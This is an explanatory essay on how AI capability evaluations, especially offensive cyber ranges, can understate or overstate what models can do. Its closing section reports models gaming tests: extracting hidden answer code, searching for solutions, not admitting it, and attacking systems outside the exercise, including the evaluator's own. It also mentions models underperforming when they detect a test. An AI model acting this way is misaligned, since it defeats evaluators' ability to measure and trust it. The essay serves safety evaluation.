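All four rows describe the same scores, but the apparent pace of progress depends on the curve used. If the models came out at regular intervals, then with the logistic curve progress sped up throughout, with the straight line it slowed sharply at the end, and with the first lopsided curve it ended at the same pace as it began.

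More data can help a little. If one curve fits hundreds of results much better than another, a researcher has a reason to prefer it, at least if every benchmark really follows a curve of the same shape. But the best-fitting curve still doesn't settle the size of the units. With a slope of 1, the logistic formula can also be written as

score = A ÷ (A + B)

where A is eᶜ, with the model's capability C as the exponent, and B is e raised to the benchmark's difficulty D. Every predicted score is exactly the same as before, so no experiment on scores could favor one version over the other. But if capability means A rather than C, the models at 27%, 50% and 88% have capabilities of 0.37, 1 and 7.4 times B, and the second gain is ten times the first instead of twice. Whether C or A is the "real" capability is a question about what the word should mean.

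Epoch warns that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI units. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. A steady rise in ECI can therefore correspond to exponential growth in time horizon.

### What survives a change of curve

The numbers still have meaning. Any curve that always rises keeps the models in the same order. The popular symmetrical curves also agree closely in the middle of the range. The gain from 50% to 88% is 2.0 times the gain from 27% to 50% on the logistic curve, and 1.9 times on one based on the bell curve. Broad patterns, such as a year with a lot of progress or a model far ahead of its rivals, will usually look similar on all of these curves.

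The estimates can also be quite stable. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates the difficulty of each question in a group of benchmarks, including mathematics and programming tests, from the results of 12 models. It then repeats the process 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. On every benchmark, the new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the original ones. This suggests that the estimates don't depend much on any one model, but the size of the units could still be wrong in the same way every time.

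A model's index score also depends on which tests are included. The ECI uses each benchmark's average score, not the results on single questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, notes that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect make it count double, even if no model's answers changed. An index with many programming tests will tend to favor models that are good at programming.

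So the defense of such indexes works for claims about which model is ahead, but not for claims about how far a model has moved toward a threshold. In its review of Mythos Preview, Epoch built an index from about fifteen cybersecurity tests and put the model seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A different curve might change the seven-month estimate, but Mythos Preview would very probably still be ahead. Order is also enough to support a warning. If a new model clearly outperforms one that has already crossed a threshold, on tests relevant to that threshold, the developer should assume that the new model has crossed it too. But order can't support a claim that a model is 60% of the way to a threshold, or that the last release moved twice as far toward it as the one before.

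### One comparison at four levels of difficulty

A single average also hides which tasks a model has learned to do. Irregular's main test of Astra was FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in which a model attacks real software and devices that contain no planted flaws. As Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains, the company sorts the challenges into four bands by predicted difficulty before any model attempts them. It considers, for example, how closely security researchers have already examined the target and how strong its defenses are. Sol solved 34 of the challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). By band, the results were:

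| Band | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logistic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 49 | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 15 | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 22 | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0 | unknown |

The last column applies the logistic curve with a slope of 1. The gains in that column differ, but they would be about the same if the two models differed only in one general ability and the bands differed only in difficulty. The easy challenges may be more alike than the others, which would make their curve steeper, or Astra may have improved most at something that easy challenges in particular require. In either case, the improvement can't be described by a single number.

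The overall figures of 15% and 38% also depend on how many challenges Irregular put in each band. With the same success rates in each band, a test of 70 easy, 20 medium and 10 hard challenges would give Sol an average of about 15% and Astra 54%. A test of 10 easy, 30 medium, 20 hard and 40 elite challenges would give Sol 9% and Astra 23%. The gain between the same two models would be about 40 points on the first test and 14 on the second.

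The difficulty bands may be out of order for a particular model. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard than on medium. Irregular warns that its difficulty prediction for a single challenge can be inaccurate, and these results suggest the problem may extend to whole bands. Difficulty also changes over time. A challenge gets easier once somebody publishes the flaw and may become impossible after a patch, so Irregular compares models only on the same version of the test and at the same time. If a model scores 50% on the hard band next year, that won't necessarily be 11 points of progress over Astra.

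For a threshold about well-defended targets, the elite band is probably the most relevant, but it has only seven challenges. A model able to solve one in five challenges of that kind would still fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Astra and Sol both solved none, so these results can't show whether Astra got any closer than Sol to solving one. OpenAI, which also had other evidence, judged that Astra had met its Critical threshold.

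## Why can a model go from partial to full success in one release?

An attack on a company network can take dozens of steps, and an attacker who can't get past one of them can't finish. A model that handles most of the steps well may therefore still fail every time, while a successor that is only slightly more reliable at each step finishes regularly.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a task has n steps, which a model has to complete in order. It succeeds at each step with probability p, however the earlier steps went, and the first failure ends the run. The model then completes the first step with probability p, the first two with probability p × p, and all n with probability

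full success = pⁿ

The average number of steps completed follows from the same reasoning. The model completes step 1 in a share p of its runs, step 2 in a share p², and so on, so the average is p + p² + … + pⁿ. This is a geometric series, and it adds up to

average steps completed = p(1 − pⁿ) ÷ (1 − p)

For a task with 32 steps, the two formulas give these results:

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Milestone score | Full success |
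|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 12% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 27% | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 48% | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 63% | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 85% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 98% | 97% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 80% to 90% still almost never finishes the attack. If the rate rises from 90% to 99%, the model fails at one step in a hundred instead of one in ten, and it finishes 72% of the time instead of 3%. The milestone score rises before the full success rate does, so it gives some warning. But few people who read that a model completes 27% of an attack would guess that a successor with a tenth as many failures per step would usually complete all of it.

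The same improvement can look minor on a test of single skills. On Irregular's short tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 85% of the time on average and GPT-6 Astra 100%. If a longer job required ten such tasks in a row, a model with an 85% success rate on each would finish about 20% of the time, while one that never failed would always finish. On Irregular's long scenarios, which mix many skills, Astra succeeded more than twice as often as Sol and solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. Some of its remaining failures may come from skills that hadn't improved, such as evasion.

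A model can also become more reliable by catching its own mistakes. Suppose a model with a 90% success rate per step learns to notice each failure and retry the step once, again with a 90% chance of success. It now fails a step only if both tries fail, so its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.1², or 99%. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps goes from 3% to 72%, although it is no better at any single try. This improvement might hardly show on a short quiz, where the model answers each question once and moves on.

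### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The model in the table that finishes 3% of its runs would have about a 29% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and would need around a hundred attempts to reach 97%.

More tries don't help against a target where the model fails every time. Suppose a model can always break into three companies out of ten and never into the other seven. Its success rate is 30%, but ten attempts against one of the seven would all fail. This protects the seven companies, but a criminal who doesn't care which company pays can move on to the next.

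### The Last Ones

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, has published results that can be compared with this arithmetic. Its cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from the first survey to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

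The table shows the success rate per step that would produce each average if all steps were equally hard, and how often a model with that rate should finish.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success rate per step | Implied full success | Actual full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

The formula roughly fits Mythos Preview, because a model with a 46% chance of finishing would finish three or fewer of ten runs about a quarter of the time. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because a model with a 22% chance would fail all ten runs only about 9% of the time. Ten runs are too few to reject the formula for either model, but both finished less often than the formula predicts.

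The unfinished runs also suggest that the steps aren't equally hard. Ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220, and the three complete runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, while the formula implies 13 or 14. They got well into the attack and then stopped, as they would if some of the hardest steps came in the second half. They also got only a little further than the average Opus 4.6 run, so most of the six-step difference between the two models comes from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished.

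One very hard step is enough to produce results like those of Opus 4.6. Suppose a model succeeds at 31 of an attack's 32 steps 99% of the time, but at step 17 only 10% of the time. It would complete 16 steps on average and finish 7% of its runs, so ten failures in a row would not be surprising. If the next release improved only at step 17, to 60%, it would complete 22 steps on average and finish 44% of its runs. The developer would see its models go from completing half the attack to regularly completing all of it because of an improvement in one skill.

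A model that gets stuck at one step might find the later steps easy, so it can also improve unexpectedly once it gets past the bottleneck. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure didn't necessarily show it was weak at attacking industrial systems.

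AISI then received a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If every step were equally hard, raising the completion rate on The Last Ones from 30% to 60% would require the success rate per step to rise from 96.3% to 98.4%. The rise could also be partly due to chance, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, but the first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. AISI notes that capability can jump without a new release, since the developer can keep improving a model under the same name.

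The formula simplifies these runs. A failed try at a step doesn't end a run on The Last Ones, because the model can keep trying until it reaches its compute limit. The success rate per step is therefore the chance of getting past the step at all within that limit, and a higher limit can raise it. The range was also easier to attack than a real company's network, because it had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

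### Measuring the steps separately

When a model gets stuck, a tester can still test it on the later steps by starting it beyond the obstacle. Google DeepMind published a method based on this idea in 2024, when models still failed many long tasks completely. The tester divides a task into milestones and starts the model at each one as if it had completed everything before. Multiplying the success rates at all the milestones gives an estimate of the model's chance of completing the whole task, whereas a milestone score only counts how far the model got.

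The method is useful when successes are rare. Suppose a task has two steps and the model succeeds at each one time in 20, so it completes the whole task one time in 400. A tester who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes, and the runs provide little information about the second step because 95% of them end at the first. If the tester instead tries each step 100 times, the model will succeed about five times at each, and the tester can multiply the two rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. In a simulation of this example, these estimates had 9.5 times less variance than those from complete runs.

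Other researchers tested the method later that year on ten small computer tasks, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times in full and estimated the same success rate from milestones. The estimates were generally accurate when a run counted as a success only if the model completed every milestone in the planned order. When any correct final answer counted, the method usually underestimated the success rate. In seven of the ten tasks, the actual rate lay outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval. On a task with puzzles hidden in a series of folders, the estimate was 39% and the actual rate was 79%. On a calculation about quantities of gas, the figures were 56% and 91%.

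The models had solved problems in ways that the milestones left out. They sometimes did the steps in a different order, skipped one or guessed its result. In a problem about running speed, the testers expected an intermediate answer in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour and still got the right answer. An attacker can also depart from the expected steps, so an estimate made by multiplying the success rates of those steps can make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

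Estimates can also be too high when testers start a model from someone else's work, because this removes problems the model would have created for itself. On one task, the model usually did the first step badly even when it passed, which made the second step harder. When testers started the second step from a good solution written by a person, they estimated a 4.3% success rate for the whole task. The actual rate was 1%.

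### Zero Energy

The builders of The Last Ones planted a route for an attacker to find. AISI's next ranges were harder, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has no planted route. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with a reviewed security design, where a model has to discover its own way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

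In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Full success | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an infrastructure problem unrelated to the test stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The range's builders were surprised, and Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to organisations that may have to defend themselves.

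A model can go from failing every attempt to succeeding at every attempt with a much smaller improvement at each step of a task. A model with a 5% chance of finishing would fail all of a dozen attempts more often than not, and one with a 78% chance would succeed in all of them about one time in 20. If Zero Energy were a chain of 32 equal steps, those two models would have success rates per step of about 91% and 99%. The number and difficulty of the real steps may be quite different, so this only illustrates how small the change per step could have been.

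Another possible explanation is that the Astra models can do something at a critical point that Sol can't. Constantin reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its ranges before. That would fit a bottleneck better than a general gain in reliability. The success counts are compatible with both explanations, and both could have contributed, since a model that runs experiments will also catch more of its own mistakes.

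Full success no longer distinguishes the two Astra models on this range, but time and cost still do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took a little over a third as long as its predecessor's. At $168 a run, an attacker could afford many attempts at a network where the model usually failed.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes important limits of the test: the models ran without their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI says the results don't reflect performance with the safeguards on, as they are for the public.

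The missing security team could make a large difference, because a small chance of detection at each step compounds over a long attack, just as a small chance of error does. Suppose a model never makes a mistake, but each of its 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then stops the attack. It would succeed only 19% of the time. A real team might notice much less than that, or notice too late, and some steps leave hardly any trace. Still, a model that always succeeds when nobody is watching could succeed much less often against a company that monitors its network.

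How much the head start mattered depends on which steps it replaced. On a chain of 32 equal steps with a 95% success rate each, skipping eight steps would raise full success from 19% to 29%. Skipping the one step that a model can't do would matter far more. AISI nevertheless judged that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra on different targets, found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, meaning those set up to resist attack as far as possible. The findings are compatible because a network can follow good security practice and still be easier to break into than the best-protected systems.

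### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were debating sudden jumps in ability well before models could attack networks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they collected dozens of examples. In one test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump at 68 billion parameters. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have led someone to predict that the larger models would fail too.

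People had also taken such failures for lasting limits. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training might be the cause, and proposed trying a different kind of model. Google later scaled up the same general kind of model to 540 billion parameters, and it scored well above chance.

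In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead that the jumps come from how researchers score the models' answers. Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group (2026) reduces the argument in its slides to one quantity, the chance that each token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer is correct. If that chance rises smoothly, a score that changes smoothly with it will show no jump.

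As with a chain of steps, the chances of getting each part of an answer right multiply. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has four digits, and the tester accepts it only if all four are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 6%. At 80% per digit the score is 41%, and at 95% it is 81%. A tester who gave credit for each correct digit would have recorded 50%, 80% and 95%, and would have seen the improvement coming. Quanta Magazine describes this result for addition. With partial credit, models got more and more of the digits right as they grew, and the jump disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

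Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that scoring only exact answers could "disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six of their tasks, they measured how much probability the models gave to the correct answer, and this improved even among models that still scored near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on tests where the model only chose between options and had no long answer to get partly right. They added that the smoother measure didn't let them predict the model size at which the score would jump.

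The multiple-choice tests are weaker evidence than they seem. A model might raise the probability it gives to the right option from 10% to 29% and still get no credit because it gives another option 30%. With a little more improvement, it gets the question right, so the score has a cut-off even though the answer is a single letter. The objection about prediction is harder to dismiss, because knowing that the probability rises smoothly is of limited use if nobody knows how high it must be before the score rises sharply.

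Some jumps may exist under any reasonable scoring method. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer, the design behind today's language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. The paper calls this a "very strong counterargument" to the mirage claim. The result shows that a model can completely lack an ability until it reaches a certain size, but the problem is artificial, and a real task may allow several solutions, some of which need fewer layers. Scores on a test that mixes easy and hard versions of the problem could also rise gradually as models gain layers, even if each version has a sharp cut-off.

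*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this work, finds that smoother measures remove some of the jumps in scores but not others. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a jump in a score does not by itself establish a jump in the underlying skill, but this doesn't mean that every skill improves gradually.

### When the whole task is what matters

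Partial credit is the better measure of how a skill is developing, but it may be a poor measure of danger. If an attack causes harm only when it is complete, the danger jumps when full success does, even if the success rate per step rose smoothly. A person who has done most of the work of making a virus still has no virus. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were ahead on 21 of 22 steps but no more likely to finish the core tasks.

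Other attacks cause harm before they are complete. A criminal who gets halfway through a company's network may already have copied its customer records and may not need to go further. For these attacks, a model that completes 16 of 32 steps every time can be more dangerous than one that completes all 32 in a tenth of its runs and otherwise fails immediately. The milestone score is then a better measure of harm than the full-completion rate, as long as it shows which steps cause damage.

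People can also do the steps that a model can't. The imaginary model with the 10% success rate at step 17 finishes 7% of its runs alone. If an experienced hacker takes over for that one step and always succeeds, the pair finish 73% of the time. The model's end-to-end success rate without help would badly understate what the hacker could do with it. That rate would suit a threshold such as OpenAI's Critical, which is about attacks without human intervention, much better than one such as Anthropic's biological threshold, which is about how much a model helps people.

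Even when full success is the right measure, testers who want to predict a jump from success rates on individual steps would need to measure those rates very precisely. Suppose a model succeeds in 194 of 200 tries at steps like those in a 32-step attack, a rate of 97%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 93.6% to 98.6%, which implies a 12% to 64% chance of completing all 32 steps. With about 4,500 tries, testers could estimate the rate to within half a percentage point, but the range for full success would still be 32% to 44%. These estimates also assume that all the steps are equally hard and that the model has no route the testers overlooked.

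## How far can a test understate what a model can do?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it ran out of time, had poor tools or refused to try. A score is therefore usually a lower bound on what the model can do, provided its successes are genuine. Elicitation is the testers' term for getting a model to show its best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between the recorded score and the score the same model could reach with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a capability claim that doesn't cover elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

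### Prompts, tools and further training

Some failures have little to do with a model's ability. METR (2024), a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, published guidelines for telling these from real failures. If a bug cuts off the end of the instructions, or the model hands in an answer without checking it, the failure is "spurious", and the tester should fix the problem or count the run as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the failure is probably real. The tester should still try to fix such failures on a set of practice tasks, but any that remain in the actual test count against the model. METR called these recommendations informed guesses. The two kinds of failure are hard to separate because one that looks real today may disappear once somebody builds a better tool.

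On long tasks, a model depends on a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions, runs its commands and manages what it can still see of its earlier work. METR (2024) ran GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks with several scaffolds. Two publicly available ones did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold, so a tester can accidentally lower a score by choosing different software or wording.

The same experiment measured the effect of further training. GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, and 30% afterwards. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. That raised the score to 38%, though a gain that small could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for such work.

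Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published results and reached a less reassuring estimate. For most techniques, achieving the same improvement through training alone would have taken more than five times as much computation, and for some it would have taken more than 20 times as much. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training.

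These estimates are old, but developers still improve models after outsiders have tested them. The second version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones twice as often as the first. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the second version, so AISI's original result understated what a model in use outside the company could do.

### More attempts and more computation

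Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, counting both what it reads and what it writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised those limits for six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and let them submit as many as 999 answers per run. When a run got too long, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. In half of the runs, the model learned whether each answer was correct. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

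| Test | Token limit, usual and raised | Gain from more tokens | Gain from more answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
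| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, because writing more answers takes more tokens, so they can't be added together. They also varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems.

The small gains on the two software tests are partly due to generous starting token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on such tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, extra tokens made almost no difference, even though the usual limit was tiny. But letting the models answer again raised the success rate by 14 points, so a tester who only added tokens might have wrongly concluded that the models had reached their ceiling. Part of that gain depends on someone picking the best answer, because the models often replaced a good answer with a worse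 one.

Extra computation has consistently helped models with hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%.

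A run limited to 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average. If cost rises in proportion to the limit, a run limited to 660 million would cost about $130, which many criminals could afford. But a tester running 100 tasks five times each at that limit would pay about $65,000 per model. An attacker with one target can therefore easily give a model more computation than the tester did.

Irregular has proposed choosing a limit by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts at each of three limits. At $2 per attempt, one succeeds; at $10, ten do; and at $60, twelve do. The cost per success is therefore $40, $20 and $100. The middle limit is the most economical and may be a good guide to what an ordinary criminal would spend, but testing only at that limit would understate what the model could do for a government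 willing to pay $100 per success.

### Refusals

A safeguard can also lower a score. If a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and correctly answers 35 of the other 70, it scores 35%, even though it got half of the questions it attempted right. Without refusals, it could have scored above or below 50%, depending on how hard the refused questions were. To avoid this problem, AISI has developers' cyber filters switched off when it wants to measure underlying ability. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to keep low-refusal models like OpenAI's for testing, because even attackers with few resources can often get around refusals.

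A score with safeguards on is useful for judging the public product, but it is a poor estimate of what someone could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the model. A model may also perform below its ability when it detects signs of a test.

### The 2.5-million-token cap

AISI deliberately accepts a large elicitation gap in one of its main measurements, the 80% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI estimates it by giving the model hacking tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve to the success rates and finding where the curve falls to 80%. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

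The cap keeps models comparable, because a newer model can't score higher just by having a bigger budget. It also makes models fail often enough for the curve to be useful. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and it solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the cap. If a model almost never fails at any length up to 12 hours, its horizon could be 15 hours or 150, and the results would look the same. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate time horizons.

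The 2.5-million-token cap makes the measured horizon too short. AISI acknowledges that the cap and its simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. The cap affects long tasks most because they need more computation. In AISI's data, models need thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed it under the 2.5-million cap. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% on its ranges when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million.

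AISI later estimated time horizons with a limit of 50 million tokens as well:

| Model | Horizon with 2.5 million tokens | Horizon with 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier at the time of the estimate | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since it is longer than the longest task in the set. But the difference between the columns is large enough to change a decision. Suppose a government wants stronger safeguards once the horizon reaches eight hours. By the capped result, the frontier is two doublings below that threshold, while by the other it is already well past it.

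Using the higher figure for everything would instead distort trends. From the first row to the second, the horizon grows about threefold with the small budget and three and a half times with the large one. Comparing the older model's 40 minutes with the newer model's 14 hours would give a 21-fold increase, most of which came from the bigger budget. A single number can't serve as both a trend measurement and a safety bound, because testers have to keep conditions the same to measure a trend, even after better tools and larger budgets are available, while a safety bound requires the best conditions they can provide, which change every few months.

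A token cap can also understate how fast models are improving. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models make better use of a large budget. Testing with a small budget still helps show what an attacker could do cheaply.

### Safety margins

Even a very thorough test can't include a technique that somebody invents next month. A developer can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose it decides that a score of 70% means a model has crossed the threshold, and expects that improvements could add up to g percentage points before the next test. It then has to act at

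action point = threshold − g

If g is 15, the action point is 55%. A model that scores 58% needs stronger safeguards now, because it could reach 73% before the next test. A model that scores 50% could reach only 65%, so the developer can wait for the next test. A developer that tests more often can use a smaller margin. A developer that releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) needs a larger margin, because it can't take them back and others can keep improving the model.

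Estimating g is the hard part. METR's old results for GPT-4 would support very different margins. A developer that relied on METR's own 8-point gain would act at 62%, while one that relied on METR's 26-point estimate of the gain from OpenAI's training would act at 44%. The 26-point gain starts from a model without that training, so it is probably too high for a finished product, but the 8-point gain could be far too low for a new kind of technique.

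Gains on the last model may also be a poor guide to gains on the next one. Newer models often benefit more from extra computation, and if one missing skill blocks a long task, a small improvement in that skill can raise the score a lot. The same improvement adds fewer points near the top of a test than in the middle. Davidson and colleagues measured gains as the amount of extra training computation that would have the same effect. This makes techniques easier to compare, but the developer still has to convert the result into points on its own test. Eli and Joel tried to predict such gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, and warned that their work contained a lot of "guess-work".

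A very large margin isn't a good solution because the developer would probably restrict many harmless models. With g at 40, for example, it would have to act at 30%. METR recommended that another team try to beat the original score, and that evaluators later compare their projections with what models achieved. These checks would show whether past margins had been too small, though not what margin is right for the next model.

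### A mathematical model of missed danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a simple mathematical model to treat testing as a search for a lower bound on how dangerous an AI system is. In the model, danger lies on a single scale, and evaluators have tests for different levels. A system always fails tests above its true level, but tests at or below that level may miss what it can do. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger they detect.

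If the detection rate, k, is the same at every level, the chance of missing that a system has crossed a threshold is

chance of a miss = e^(−k × distance past the threshold)

Suppose the threshold is at 5 and a system has reached 10, the top of the scale. With a detection rate k of 0.5, the chance that the evaluators have detected nothing above the threshold is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. Their estimate will also be too low by an average of about 1 ÷ k, or two units, so a system at level 7 would appear to be at about 5, the threshold.

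A miss becomes much more likely if the hardest tests are scarce. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of a miss rises from 8% to about 41%. Raising the rate below level 6 from 0.5 to 2 brings it back to 9%. But Bova and colleagues find that the chance is over 80% in both cases if the threshold itself lies well above the level where tests become scarce. If evaluators concentrate on the hardest tests instead, they learn little about a system's progress until it is already dangerous.

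Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and nobody knows the real detection rates. Real dangers also don't fit on one scale. The formula may be too optimistic because it treats detections as independent. If every hard test has the same token cap, a capable system could fail all of them for that reason, and adding more such tests would hardly help. The model also assumes that tests never raise a false alarm.

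### Scores that are too high

In practice, a model can get a high score without having the ability that the test should measure. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. For example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon, here at a 50% success rate, depended almost entirely on how it counted those runs:

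| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but that can understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

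AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked computers outside the exercise or probed the test software for the answer, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked. AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. Cheating can still be evidence of danger. In one test that a setup error had made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This showed that the model would attack something else to get the answer, though not that it could solve the exercise.

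A model may also have seen the answers in its training data, as OpenAI suspected with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Signs of this include long passages copied from a published solution and a correct answer from a model that otherwise doesn't seem to understand the task. METR warns against throwing out a result just because the score is surprisingly high, since a developer could use that excuse to hide a real ability.

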